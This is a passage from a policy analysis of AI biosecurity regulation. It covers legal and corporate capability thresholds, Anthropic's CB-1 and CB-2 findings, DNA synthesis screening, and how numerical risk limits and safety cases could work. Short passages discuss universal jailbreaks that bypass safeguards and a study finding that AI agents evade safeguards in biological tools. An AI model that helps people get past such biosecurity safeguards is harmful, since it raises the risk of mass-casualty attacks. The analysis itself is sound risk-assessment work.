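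Neither American attack described earlier would clearly have met California's threshold for the number of people harmed. Only 45 of the Oregon victims went to the hospital, and the anthrax letters killed or sickened 22 people. The Tokyo sarin attack probably would have met the threshold. The threshold is therefore far below the scale of a pandemic, and a developer that considers only pandemics would miss events the law covers.

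SB 53 excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Uplift trials make a similar comparison with the internet, but they measure what people can do with the information, while the exclusion depends on whether it is available. A model that explained published material to a beginner might provide uplift while repeating only public information.

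The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

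New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. It would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's by lowering the threshold to 50 people and removing the ban. The ban would have limited risk directly, though a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable.

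Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and responded to the results. But if the developer's framework prohibits a model from giving "significant" help without defining the term, the auditor has no agreed size of effect to check against.

### A lower threshold for biological models

The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10^26 training operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

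Evo 2, one of the models behind the designed bacteriophages, shows how much the lower figure mattered. Its largest version has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each unit of data:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

Training Evo 2 took 22 times as many operations as the order's biological threshold, but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2% of California's. The order's threshold would have brought Evo 2 to the government's attention, but it would not have shown how dangerous the model was, because the count of operations is the same whether or not the developers remove viruses that infect humans from the training data.

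| Instrument | Compute threshold | Harm it describes | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25 | Easier or more harmful CBRN attacks, with no figure | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Publish and follow a framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Close to California's | Publish and follow a framework |
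| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | No figure | Report to the government |

### Agreement on help to non-experts

Because these laws leave so much to developers, companies' own thresholds largely determine when a model gets stronger safeguards. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found slight variations on one core threshold, which a model reaches if it helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats significantly more than other available resources do.

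The Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. Several policies also had thresholds for help to experts, usually involving a new or especially dangerous weapon. The table gives three companies' thresholds. Anthropic's were adopted in 2026, and the others are from the Forum's survey.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help is for | Operative words |
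| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production process | "without human intervention" (for the second route) |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making and using known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | "significantly help" |
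| Anthropic, CB-2 | Attackers such as expert teams with moderate resources | Making and using new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 | "significantly help" |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with few resources | Causing a mass casualty event | "significantly assist" |

In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its wording to refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale. This sounds more like a risk threshold, but it includes no figure for the harm or its probability.

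The policies differ more than the Forum's summary suggests. Amazon's threshold required a model to enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. If a model enabled one novice in ten to produce a known agent, OpenAI could reasonably classify it as High, while Amazon could reasonably say the model was far from Amazon's threshold. Microsoft used three levels of user skill, so a model could cross its threshold for people with a science education but not the one for people without.

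The Forum recommends combining several kinds of test to check whether a model can generate ideas, help people acquire materials, solve practical problems or do research on its own, because no single result is likely to settle whether it has reached a threshold. The Forum says that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, so reaching the threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or stronger safeguards. It admits that nobody knows which combination of results is sufficient. The Forum represents the companies that wrote these policies, so its account shows what they could agree on but doesn't establish whether the threshold is strict enough.

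### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards included filters for dangerous biology questions and stronger protection against theft of the model.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model's results triggered an early warning for its CBRN threshold.

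These decisions changed what a company needed to prove. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model would give novices dangerous help. A company that adds safeguards only when it is at least 90% sure of the danger would add none, while a company that requires safeguards until the chance falls below 5% would add them. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for any estimate from 5% to just under 90%, a range that includes most of the uncertain cases.

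The precautionary rule makes sense when a company can correct excessive caution later, because insufficient caution is harder to correct. According to the Hindustan Times, an August 2026 update to Claude Fable 5 cut its mistaken blocks of ordinary biology questions by about 85%, and in September Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access.

If neither written tests nor slow laboratory trials can rule out uplift before a release, developers following the rule will treat every new leading model as having reached the threshold. The threshold will then no longer distinguish between leading models, though the safeguards may well be justified.

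### CB-1 but not CB-2

In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This was a stronger claim than the one it made about Opus 4, because it now said the models had the relevant ability. The conclusion was still a judgement based on several kinds of evidence.

The conclusion about CB-2 is harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote in the same system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In August Anthropic said Fable 5 could "outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks", the Hindustan Times reported. Both statements are close to the wording of CB-2. They are compatible with the company's conclusion only if help with parts of the work does not amount to significant help towards a new weapon that could do more damage than Covid-19.

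When a threshold is defined by a finished weapon, it is much easier to conclude that a model is below it than that a model has passed it. Suppose a project has six stages and a model clearly helps with five. A company can cite the sixth as a reason to think the model is still below the threshold. To show that the model had passed it, testers would need evidence about the whole project, which they cannot ethically carry out. A company acting in good faith could therefore keep finding that its models are below the threshold while they become steadily more dangerous.

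Anthropic added protections for both kinds of risk anyway. That was the cautious choice, but the CB-2 threshold did not require it, so outsiders cannot predict whether the company will do it again. Anthropic could commit in advance to intermediate levels based on measurable trial results, such as how much faster experts finish a difficult step or how often they correct the model. These levels would still be proxies for danger, but the company would have less room to reinterpret them after seeing the results.

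### No numerical tolerance

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their December 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that none of the 12 expressed its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability.

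Three companies, xAI, OpenAI and the start-up Magic, defined severe harm at least partly in numbers. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count under xAI's definition and California's law, but would not meet OpenAI's casualty figure.

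Such figures do not measure how much risk a company accepts unless they include a probability. SaferAI's researchers also found no company that documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost none that sought outside guidance on it.

No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards either, such as requiring that attempts to bypass its filters succeed less than 1% of the time. Most companies also tracked only what their models could do and ignored changes in the outside world. The danger from an unchanged model can grow if laboratory work becomes cheaper or more people want to carry out an attack.

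OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them consider how much risk they added to the risk from competitors. Anthropic's clause allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. Such clauses make it easier for each company to justify its own risks by pointing to its rivals, a problem that Koessler and colleagues described.

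Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores depend on what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain, and SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. The finding that probabilities were missing is more objective, because anyone can check the documents. The assessment covered only what companies published, so it could have missed stricter practices that they kept private.

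Some of the documents have since changed. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company promised to pause training more capable models if it could not meet its safety requirements. Anthropic weakened that promise in version 3.0, from February 2026, under which it does not have to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Governments can also lower biological risk without changing any AI model. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check each order and the customer's identity. These checks work regardless of which model advised the customer, even if it was an open-weight model that its developer can no longer control.

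The American government has used research funding to promote these checks. The 2023 executive order on AI made compliance with screening standards a condition of federal life science funding (Science|Business, *US launches new controls to guard against AI*). The resulting framework required funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A May 2025 order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

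The replacement U.S. DNA screening policy came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says it will take full effect in October 2027. People and institutions with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen its orders with a system that the standards agency NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

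The 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers' assurances. Under the new policy, NIST will test suppliers and screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These rules are more specific than most company policies on AI. An inspector can check whether a supplier screened an order, but nobody can directly check whether a model's help was "significant".

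The policy applies only to buyers with federal funding, and a later president could change it. In June 2026 scientists, technologists and former officials signed GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The Hindustan Times lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Their support may be sincere, but AI companies also benefit from a rule that makes another industry do the screening.

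Bills in Congress could extend the screening duty. Senator Tom Cotton's S. 3741 would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill and cover all suppliers, whether or not the buyer has federal money.

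In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the American market, without any new treaty. She also notes parallel initiatives in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and warns that industry could gain too much influence over the rules.

A separate White House policy covers high-risk biological research itself. In Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said some research was too risky to pursue. He said the policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting on high-risk work.

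### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to defend against biological threats. The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Its first projects will aim to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

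OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, mostly in kind. OpenAI is offering computing power and model credits, and Anthropic is offering credits and technical support. The value of the credits depends on how much the biosecurity lab needs the models and what the companies charge for them. The UK government also announced £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens and another £120 million for the AI Security Institute (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*).

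The DNA rules and the lab would affect different parts of Righetti's risk model. Screening could reduce the share of people who succeed in making a virus, and so the probability of an epidemic. The lab's faster vaccines would mainly reduce deaths. If they halved his estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would also halve, but the yearly probability of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths might hardly change. The lab's work would then count fully toward meeting a limit on expected deaths, but hardly at all toward meeting a limit on that probability. Neither improvement would affect whether an AI model crosses the companies' capability thresholds, because the model would be just as capable as before.

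## What a limit of one in 100,000 would mean

Wasil and colleagues propose a numerical limit on risk, which current laws and company policies lack. The regulator would set the limit, and developers would have to show that they stay below it, not just that there is no clear evidence of danger.

British nuclear operators already carry this burden of proof. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that the standard site licence requires an operator to produce an adequate safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe.

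Wasil and colleagues list eight categories. These are three of them:

| Category | Event | Example limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Weapons made with AI's help create a major risk to global security | 1 in 100,000 |
| Misinformation | False information spread with AI seriously threatens national security or democracy | 1 in 10,000 |
| Economic shock | Automation causes an unexpected shock for which society has not prepared | 1 in 1,000 |

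The paper describes its categories and limits as illustrations that should not replace a proper process for choosing them. Judging the biological limit as a finished rule would be unfair, but working through it shows what a regulator would have to decide.

### Missing details

The proposal does not specify the period the limit covers. A yearly limit would allow a developer a total risk of about one in 10,000 over a decade, while a limit for the whole decade would allow one in a million per year.

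The size of the harm is also unspecified, because "a major global security risk" could mean a failed attack that alarms governments or a pandemic that kills millions. A limit of one in 100,000 is harder to meet if it covers every attack with at least 50 victims than if it covers only epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths.

The limit seems to apply to each developer separately, since the wording refers to a developer's own practices. It is less clear whether the limit covers only the risk that AI adds. "AI-enabled" seems to exclude attacks in which AI played no part, but it could include an attack by someone who used a chatbot and would have succeeded without it.

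The calculations below treat the limit as yearly and use Righetti's estimates for epidemics caused by lone attackers.

### Total risk or added risk

Righetti estimates the yearly risk at 0.15% without further help from AI. That is 150 times the limit, so the limit can only apply to added risk. AI would then be allowed to raise the yearly risk from 0.150% to at most 0.151%.

In his main AI scenario, the risk rises to 1.05%, so AI adds 0.9 percentage points, which is 900 times the limit. Safeguards would have to remove about 99.9% of this added risk to meet the limit. The table shows the same calculation with other estimates.

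| Estimate | Added yearly risk | Multiple of the limit | Share that safeguards must remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti's medians | 0.9 points | 900 | 99.89% |
| His reviewers' medians | 0.5 points | 500 | 99.80% |
| Approximate averages of his simulations | 2.25 points | 2,250 | 99.96% |
| His inputs, with a tenth as many willing attackers | 0.12 points | 120 | 99.17% |

These figures are rough, partly because subtracting one median from another does not give the median difference. But even if Righetti overestimates attackers' willingness tenfold, safeguards would still have to remove more than 99% of the added risk to meet the limit.

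A single safeguard that removed 99% of the 0.9 percentage points would leave nine times the limit. Two safeguards that each stopped 97% of attackers would be enough if their failures were independent, because only 0.09% of attackers would get past both, but the failures probably would not be independent. If one attacker in 500 could avoid both safeguards, for example by being a scientist with approved access, those attackers alone would add 1.8 in 100,000.

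### One developer or ten

If ten developers each add a risk of one in 100,000, together they add about one in 10,000. To keep the combined risk to one in 100,000, a regulator would have to limit each developer to one in a million, and revise that limit whenever a developer entered or left the market.

Adding the risks in this way assumes that each developer's model creates a separate danger. Suppose instead that ten developers offer equally helpful models, which together add the full 0.9 points. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would use another, and the risk would hardly fall. Each developer would therefore pass if its added risk were measured against a world with the other nine models, even though the ten together add 900 times the limit. The regulator would need a limit for AI as a whole as well as one for each developer.

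### Twenty-five expected deaths

Righetti estimates that an epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people. An annual limit of one in 100,000 would then allow 25 expected deaths a year. This is an average over many years in which nobody would die and a very rare year in which millions would. If the epidemic killed 10,000 people, the same limit would allow 0.1 expected deaths a year.

A limit on expected deaths would remove this difference, but it would also treat a rare catastrophe as no worse than frequent small accidents. Many regulators reject this and set separate limits for events that kill many people at once.

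### Limits in other industries

Wasil et al. and Koessler et al. both look to other dangerous industries for guidance. The limits in those industries apply to different events and units of activity, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

| Field | Event | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
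| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year |

The aviation limit is one ten-thousandth of one in 100,000, but it applies to a single hour of flight. If airlines worldwide fly 100 million hours a year, they could have one such failure every ten years on average and still meet the limit. The American nuclear figure is also per reactor, so 100 reactors at the limit would have one case of core damage a century on average, which would not necessarily kill anyone outside the plant.

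American nuclear regulators have another goal that might suit biology better. It limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. If a regulator let AI raise Righetti's baseline by 0.1%, the limit would be 1.5 in a million a year. A limit of one in 100,000 is looser, and would let AI raise the baseline by about 0.7%. Because a relative limit is a percentage of the baseline, an error in the baseline would carry over into the limit.

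The British nuclear limits concern the risk to one person. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the same two figures for the public in other industries. These limits would hardly restrict AI. Among eight billion people, 25 expected deaths a year would mean a risk of about three in a billion for each person. Even the full 0.9 points, with 22,500 expected deaths, would mean a risk of about three in a million, which is slightly above the level HSE considers broadly acceptable and far below the level it considers unacceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, acknowledges that such limits "rarely bite", because public concern about a disaster often matters much more than the risk to any one person.

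### From 50 deaths to millions

HSE therefore has a separate criterion for disasters. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works or a pipeline.

HSE derived it from a political decision about one place. In the debate over industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, ministers judged that the danger to people living nearby was just tolerable after improvements.

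The simplest way to extend the criterion to larger accidents is to keep the product of deaths and frequency constant:

frequency limit = (1/5,000) × (50/N)

Here N is the number of deaths. The annual limit is one in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths, one in a million for 10,000 and one in 250 million for 2.5 million. On this reading, the figure in Wasil and colleagues' table would suit an accident that killed 1,000 people, but would be 2,500 times too lenient for the epidemic that Righetti describes.

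The Dutch rule is stricter about large accidents, dividing the acceptable probability by 100 each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Extended to 2.5 million deaths, it gives a limit of about one in six quadrillion a year. The universe is about 14 billion years old, so nobody could seriously claim to have measured such a small risk.

Neither extension has any official standing. HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A deliberate epidemic differs even more from an accident at a chemical plant, because it has no fixed site and could affect people everywhere. Still, the calculations show that a regulator cannot defend one in 100,000 as the normal standard for a disaster that kills millions.

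HSE also applies its own number loosely, describing its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major chemical accident is possible, states that the policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk (the risk of many deaths in one accident). In the short term, companies should voluntarily make improvements whose cost is low or reasonable.

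### Choosing the number

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. Some look at the risks people already take, such as driving. Most seem to copy another industry or country. A few compare costs and benefits.

An AI regulator that copied a limit from another field could find a respectable precedent for almost any number it preferred. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a yearly probability above one in 10,000 is unacceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels sets the maximum at one in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

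Weighing risks against benefits is more principled, but difficult to do for AI. Shipping regulators used figures from aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, and measured that benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery goes to people who never pay the developer.

Many industries use two limits instead of one. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

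Suppose a model adds a yearly risk of one in 10,000, which falls between the two limits, and an extra safeguard would halve it. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the safeguard would prevent 125 expected deaths a year. If the regulator valued each life at $10 million, the developer would have to add the safeguard unless its cost, including lost research, was grossly disproportionate to $1.25 billion a year. With a single limit of one in 100,000, the developer would have to reach the limit regardless of cost and would then have no reason to reduce the risk further. Two limits would suit biology better, since safeguards can also delay vaccines, but whether a safeguard was required would still depend on an uncertain estimate of the risk.

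### The case for risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits harm directly and commits companies in advance. It also leaves developers free to choose their safeguards, as Koessler and colleagues point out. A law that required a particular kind of filter could become outdated within a year, while a limit on risk would let companies benefit from finding cheaper or better methods. But the regulator would have to check each company's risk estimate, and might need to produce its own.

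With a common unit of harm, a regulator could hold different dangers to the same standard. The example limits don't do this because they fix only the probability. If a biological attack killed 2.5 million people and a cyberattack killed 2,500, their shared limit would allow a thousand times as many expected deaths from the biological attack. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the risks would bring much of the benefit of a common unit even without a limit.

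### The case against

The main objection is still that the risk is hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues note that this is partly because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weaknesses. This division is a particular problem for biology, because a company has few ways to learn how many people would attempt an attack.

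Critics also compare AI models to electricity, which has many uses that its suppliers cannot foresee or control. The law already limits which consequences a person must answer for in such cases, and a regulator could do the same. Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold is most justified when a single event could cause enormous harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. A biological attack planned with a developer's own chatbot fits that description well.

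Companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, so a regulator could require a different assessor for each step, such as acquiring a weapon or releasing it. No assessor would then control the total. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but assessors could still be too optimistic in good faith. Fouchier, for example, reached his figure of once in 33 billion years by multiplying probabilities that each looked plausible.

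Setting any limit requires judging how much to spend to save a life and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. People will disagree about this, but a company that releases a model without setting a numerical limit has still made that judgement, because it has accepted some level of risk on everyone's behalf.

British officials met similar objections over nuclear power. HSE recalls that many experts thought such estimates too uncertain, and too difficult for most people to understand. It answered that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. That is a good argument for publishing estimates of biological risk with their full ranges, but a weaker one for making a company's right to release a model depend on them.

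### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to judge whether all plants need a new requirement. ONR likewise advises its inspectors that they may concentrate mainly on the hazard where knowledge of a risk is uncertain.

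Righetti's model shows how a risk limit could translate into a limit on uplift. With his rounded inputs, each extra percentage point of science graduates who can make a virus adds about 0.04 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. If nothing else changes, a limit of one in 100,000 on that added risk allows the share of graduates who succeed to rise by 0.025 points, or one more success for every 4,000 graduates, which no trial with a few hundred participants could detect. If safeguards stopped 99% of misuse, the share could rise by 2.5 points, or one more success for every 40 graduates.

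The capability threshold would then be 2.5 points with those safeguards in place, and a model that exceeded it would need stronger ones. But that number depends heavily on how many people would attempt an attack. The threshold would be 25 points if graduates were ten times less willing than Righetti thinks, and 0.25 if they were ten times more willing. A regulator would have to choose within that range on other grounds, such as how much research the safeguards would obstruct and whether the developer could correct a mistake after release.

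A risk estimate could still be used directly. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding the limit could oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, either of which might have the power to stop the release. It could also trigger further tests by outsiders. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten may be accurate enough to decide who should examine a release, but not whether the release is safe. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit, as Wasil and colleagues propose, because the public would bear most of the harm if a company set it too high.

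## What evidence could show that a risk is below the limit

A developer could try to show that it meets the limit of one in 100,000 by testing its safeguards many times, relying on several barriers at once, or arguing from a wider body of evidence. As before, the calculations treat the limit as yearly and apply it to the risk that AI adds.

### Testing without a failure

Ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes 300,000 independent trials without a failure, by the rule of three. With a single failure, it would take about 474,000. Testing 300,000 participants would cost $3.7 billion at the 2025 laboratory trial's cost per person, and the result would still apply only to harmless tasks.

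A developer could run far fewer tests if it measured only its safeguards and took the other factors from a risk model. In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds 900 times as much risk as the limit allows. The safeguards would then have to let through fewer than one in 900 of the attackers whom AI would otherwise help. The developer could show this with 2,700 trials without a failure, but the conclusion would depend on Righetti's estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. If ten times as many people would, the developer would need 27,000 trials.

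The rule also holds only if future attempts resemble the trials, as they would if attackers and testers were drawn at random from the same population. But real attackers can learn which methods have failed and try others. One person may also find and publish a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. The earlier trials would then be almost useless for predicting whether the next attempt will succeed.

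Wasil and colleagues accept that tests are more convincing when they are numerous, varied and representative, and when testers try to make the model fail. They also warned in 2024 that AI systems were highly vulnerable to such attempts. Hiring testers who are more skilled than the expected attackers makes the result more cautious, but a small team working for a few weeks may still miss something that millions of users find over a year.

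### Several barriers at once

Suppose an attacker has to get past a model's safeguards, a DNA supplier's checks and a system for detecting suspicious behaviour, and each lets through one attempt in 50. If the barriers are independent, one attempt in 125,000 (50³) gets past all three. Testing each barrier separately seems to make this rate much easier to prove, since 150 trials without a failure would be enough to check each one.

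But if there is a 1% chance that all three barriers fail together, about one attempt in 100 succeeds. To keep the risk within the limit of one in 100,000, that chance would have to be below one in 500,000. The developer would again have to prove that a probability is tiny, and testing each barrier separately would not measure it.

Differences between attackers can have a similar effect even if no single event disables all the barriers. Suppose 2% of attackers are skilled enough to pass each barrier half the time, while the rest pass each about 1% of the time. Each barrier still lets through about one attempt in 50 on average, so the test results look the same as before. But about one attacker in 400 gets past all three, over 300 times the rate calculated by multiplying the three averages.

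AI can also weaken barriers outside the chatbot. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez et al., 2026) found that safeguards built into biological software were ineffective at stopping current AI agents from assisting with misuse. An attacker who gets past one company's safeguards may therefore gain an assistant that helps them get past the next barrier, so a calculation that treats the two barriers as independent would underestimate the risk.

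### When the argument is wrong

A developer might instead calculate the risk from what it knows about its model, its safeguards and likely attackers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the answer to such a calculation holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

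P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound, which is the figure a safety report would normally give. P(X|not A) is the risk if the argument has a serious flaw, and P(not A) is the chance that it has one.

Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk at one in a million. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were:

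(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

The result is 1.1 in 100,000, slightly above the limit, although the developer's own figure was a tenth of the limit. Almost all of the total comes from the chance of a flaw, so it would still be just above one in 100,000 even if the developer's figure were one in a billion.

If the safety argument for a capable AI model is flawed, the risk could easily be higher than one in 1,000. Righetti's main scenario implies an added risk of 0.9% if the developer's safeguards turn out not to work at all. The table shows the total risk when the argument's estimate is one in a million.

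| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if the risk is then 0.1% | Total if the risk is then 0.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 in 100,000 | 90 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1.1 in 100,000 | 9.1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |

With the higher risk, the regulator would have to be 99.9% sure that the argument was sound, and it is hard to be that sure of any scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Since many flawed papers do not warrant retraction, the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Righetti's risk model had 11 reviewers, but his report still describes one of the model's six factors in two contradictory ways.

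For example, before an American particle collider began operating, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than two in a billion.

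The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed a flaw in the safety argument. The physicists had relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, whatever the risk. The corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion. The flaw had not put anyone in danger, but experts had missed it when estimating the risk that the collider would destroy the Earth.

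When an argument puts the risk at one in a million, a flaw in the argument could mean that the true risk is much higher, but the true risk can be lower by at most one in a million. The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower risk is therefore fair for ordinary risks, but not for risks estimated to be this small.

Any argument that a risk is low might be wrong, but Ord and colleagues say that adding a second, independent argument helps. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. In the example where the risk is 0.1% after a flaw, the total would then fall to about 1.1 in a million, comfortably within the limit. Similarly, physicists argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate, and gave further arguments that the Earth would be safe even if they did not.

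Independent arguments about biological attacks are harder to find, because almost all of them rely on an estimate of how many people would try. If that estimate is wrong, those arguments fail together. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation, setting up an opposing team to look for flaws, and testing the model's predictions about smaller, more common events. For example, a biological risk model could predict how many serious attempts the authorities should discover each year. This would be a useful check, though it would miss attempts that stay secret.

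Very small probabilities can sometimes be known. Lottery organisers, for example, can calculate odds of less than one in a million because they know exactly how the draw works, but nobody knows nearly as much about potential attackers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study of dangerous experiments, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. When an estimate is that low, the only part of the risk worth discussing is the chance that someone has made a mistake.

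### Claiming that a model lacks the ability

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that a model adds less than a certain amount of risk, and breaks it into smaller claims that others can check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has dangerous abilities and argues that safeguards prevent people from using them.

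An inability case is simpler because it does not depend on how users behave. If a model knows too little biology to help anyone, getting past its safeguards achieves nothing. The evidence comes mostly from the benchmarks and trials described earlier, and it would have to be very strong to show that the risk is below the limit. In the invented example about test scores, a low score on a good test lowered the estimated chance that a model would give dangerous help from 20% to 2%. If such help would add 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk, a 2% chance of it adds an expected 0.018 points, which is 18 times the limit.

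Developers can hardly make an inability case for the leading models any more. Anthropic has concluded that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have reached its threshold for significant help with known weapons. An inability case may still work for small models, or for a narrower claim about new weapons.

### Four kinds of evidence

Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence a regulator could ask for (behavioural, cognitive and developmental) and add operational evidence about the company.

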